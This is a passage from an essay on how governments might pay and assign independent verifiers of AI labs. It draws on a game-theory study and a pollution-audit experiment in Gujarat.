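How the government pays verifiers also matters. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory to study a similar market. They warn against rewarding verifiers only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because labs will adjust to how closely they are checked, and verifiers will then have little reason to invent better tests. They recommend that the government pay verifiers regularly and withhold the money if it finds that they missed something they should have caught.

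There is good evidence from another industry that the accuracy of audits depends on how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories had been choosing and paying their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in that group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

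Labs could likewise pay into a fund and accept whichever licensed verifier they were assigned. But verifiers would no longer compete for customers by being better, and Hadfield and Clark expect that competition to produce new methods. The government would have to reward better verifiers another way, perhaps by assigning more reviews to those whose earlier findings had held up best.
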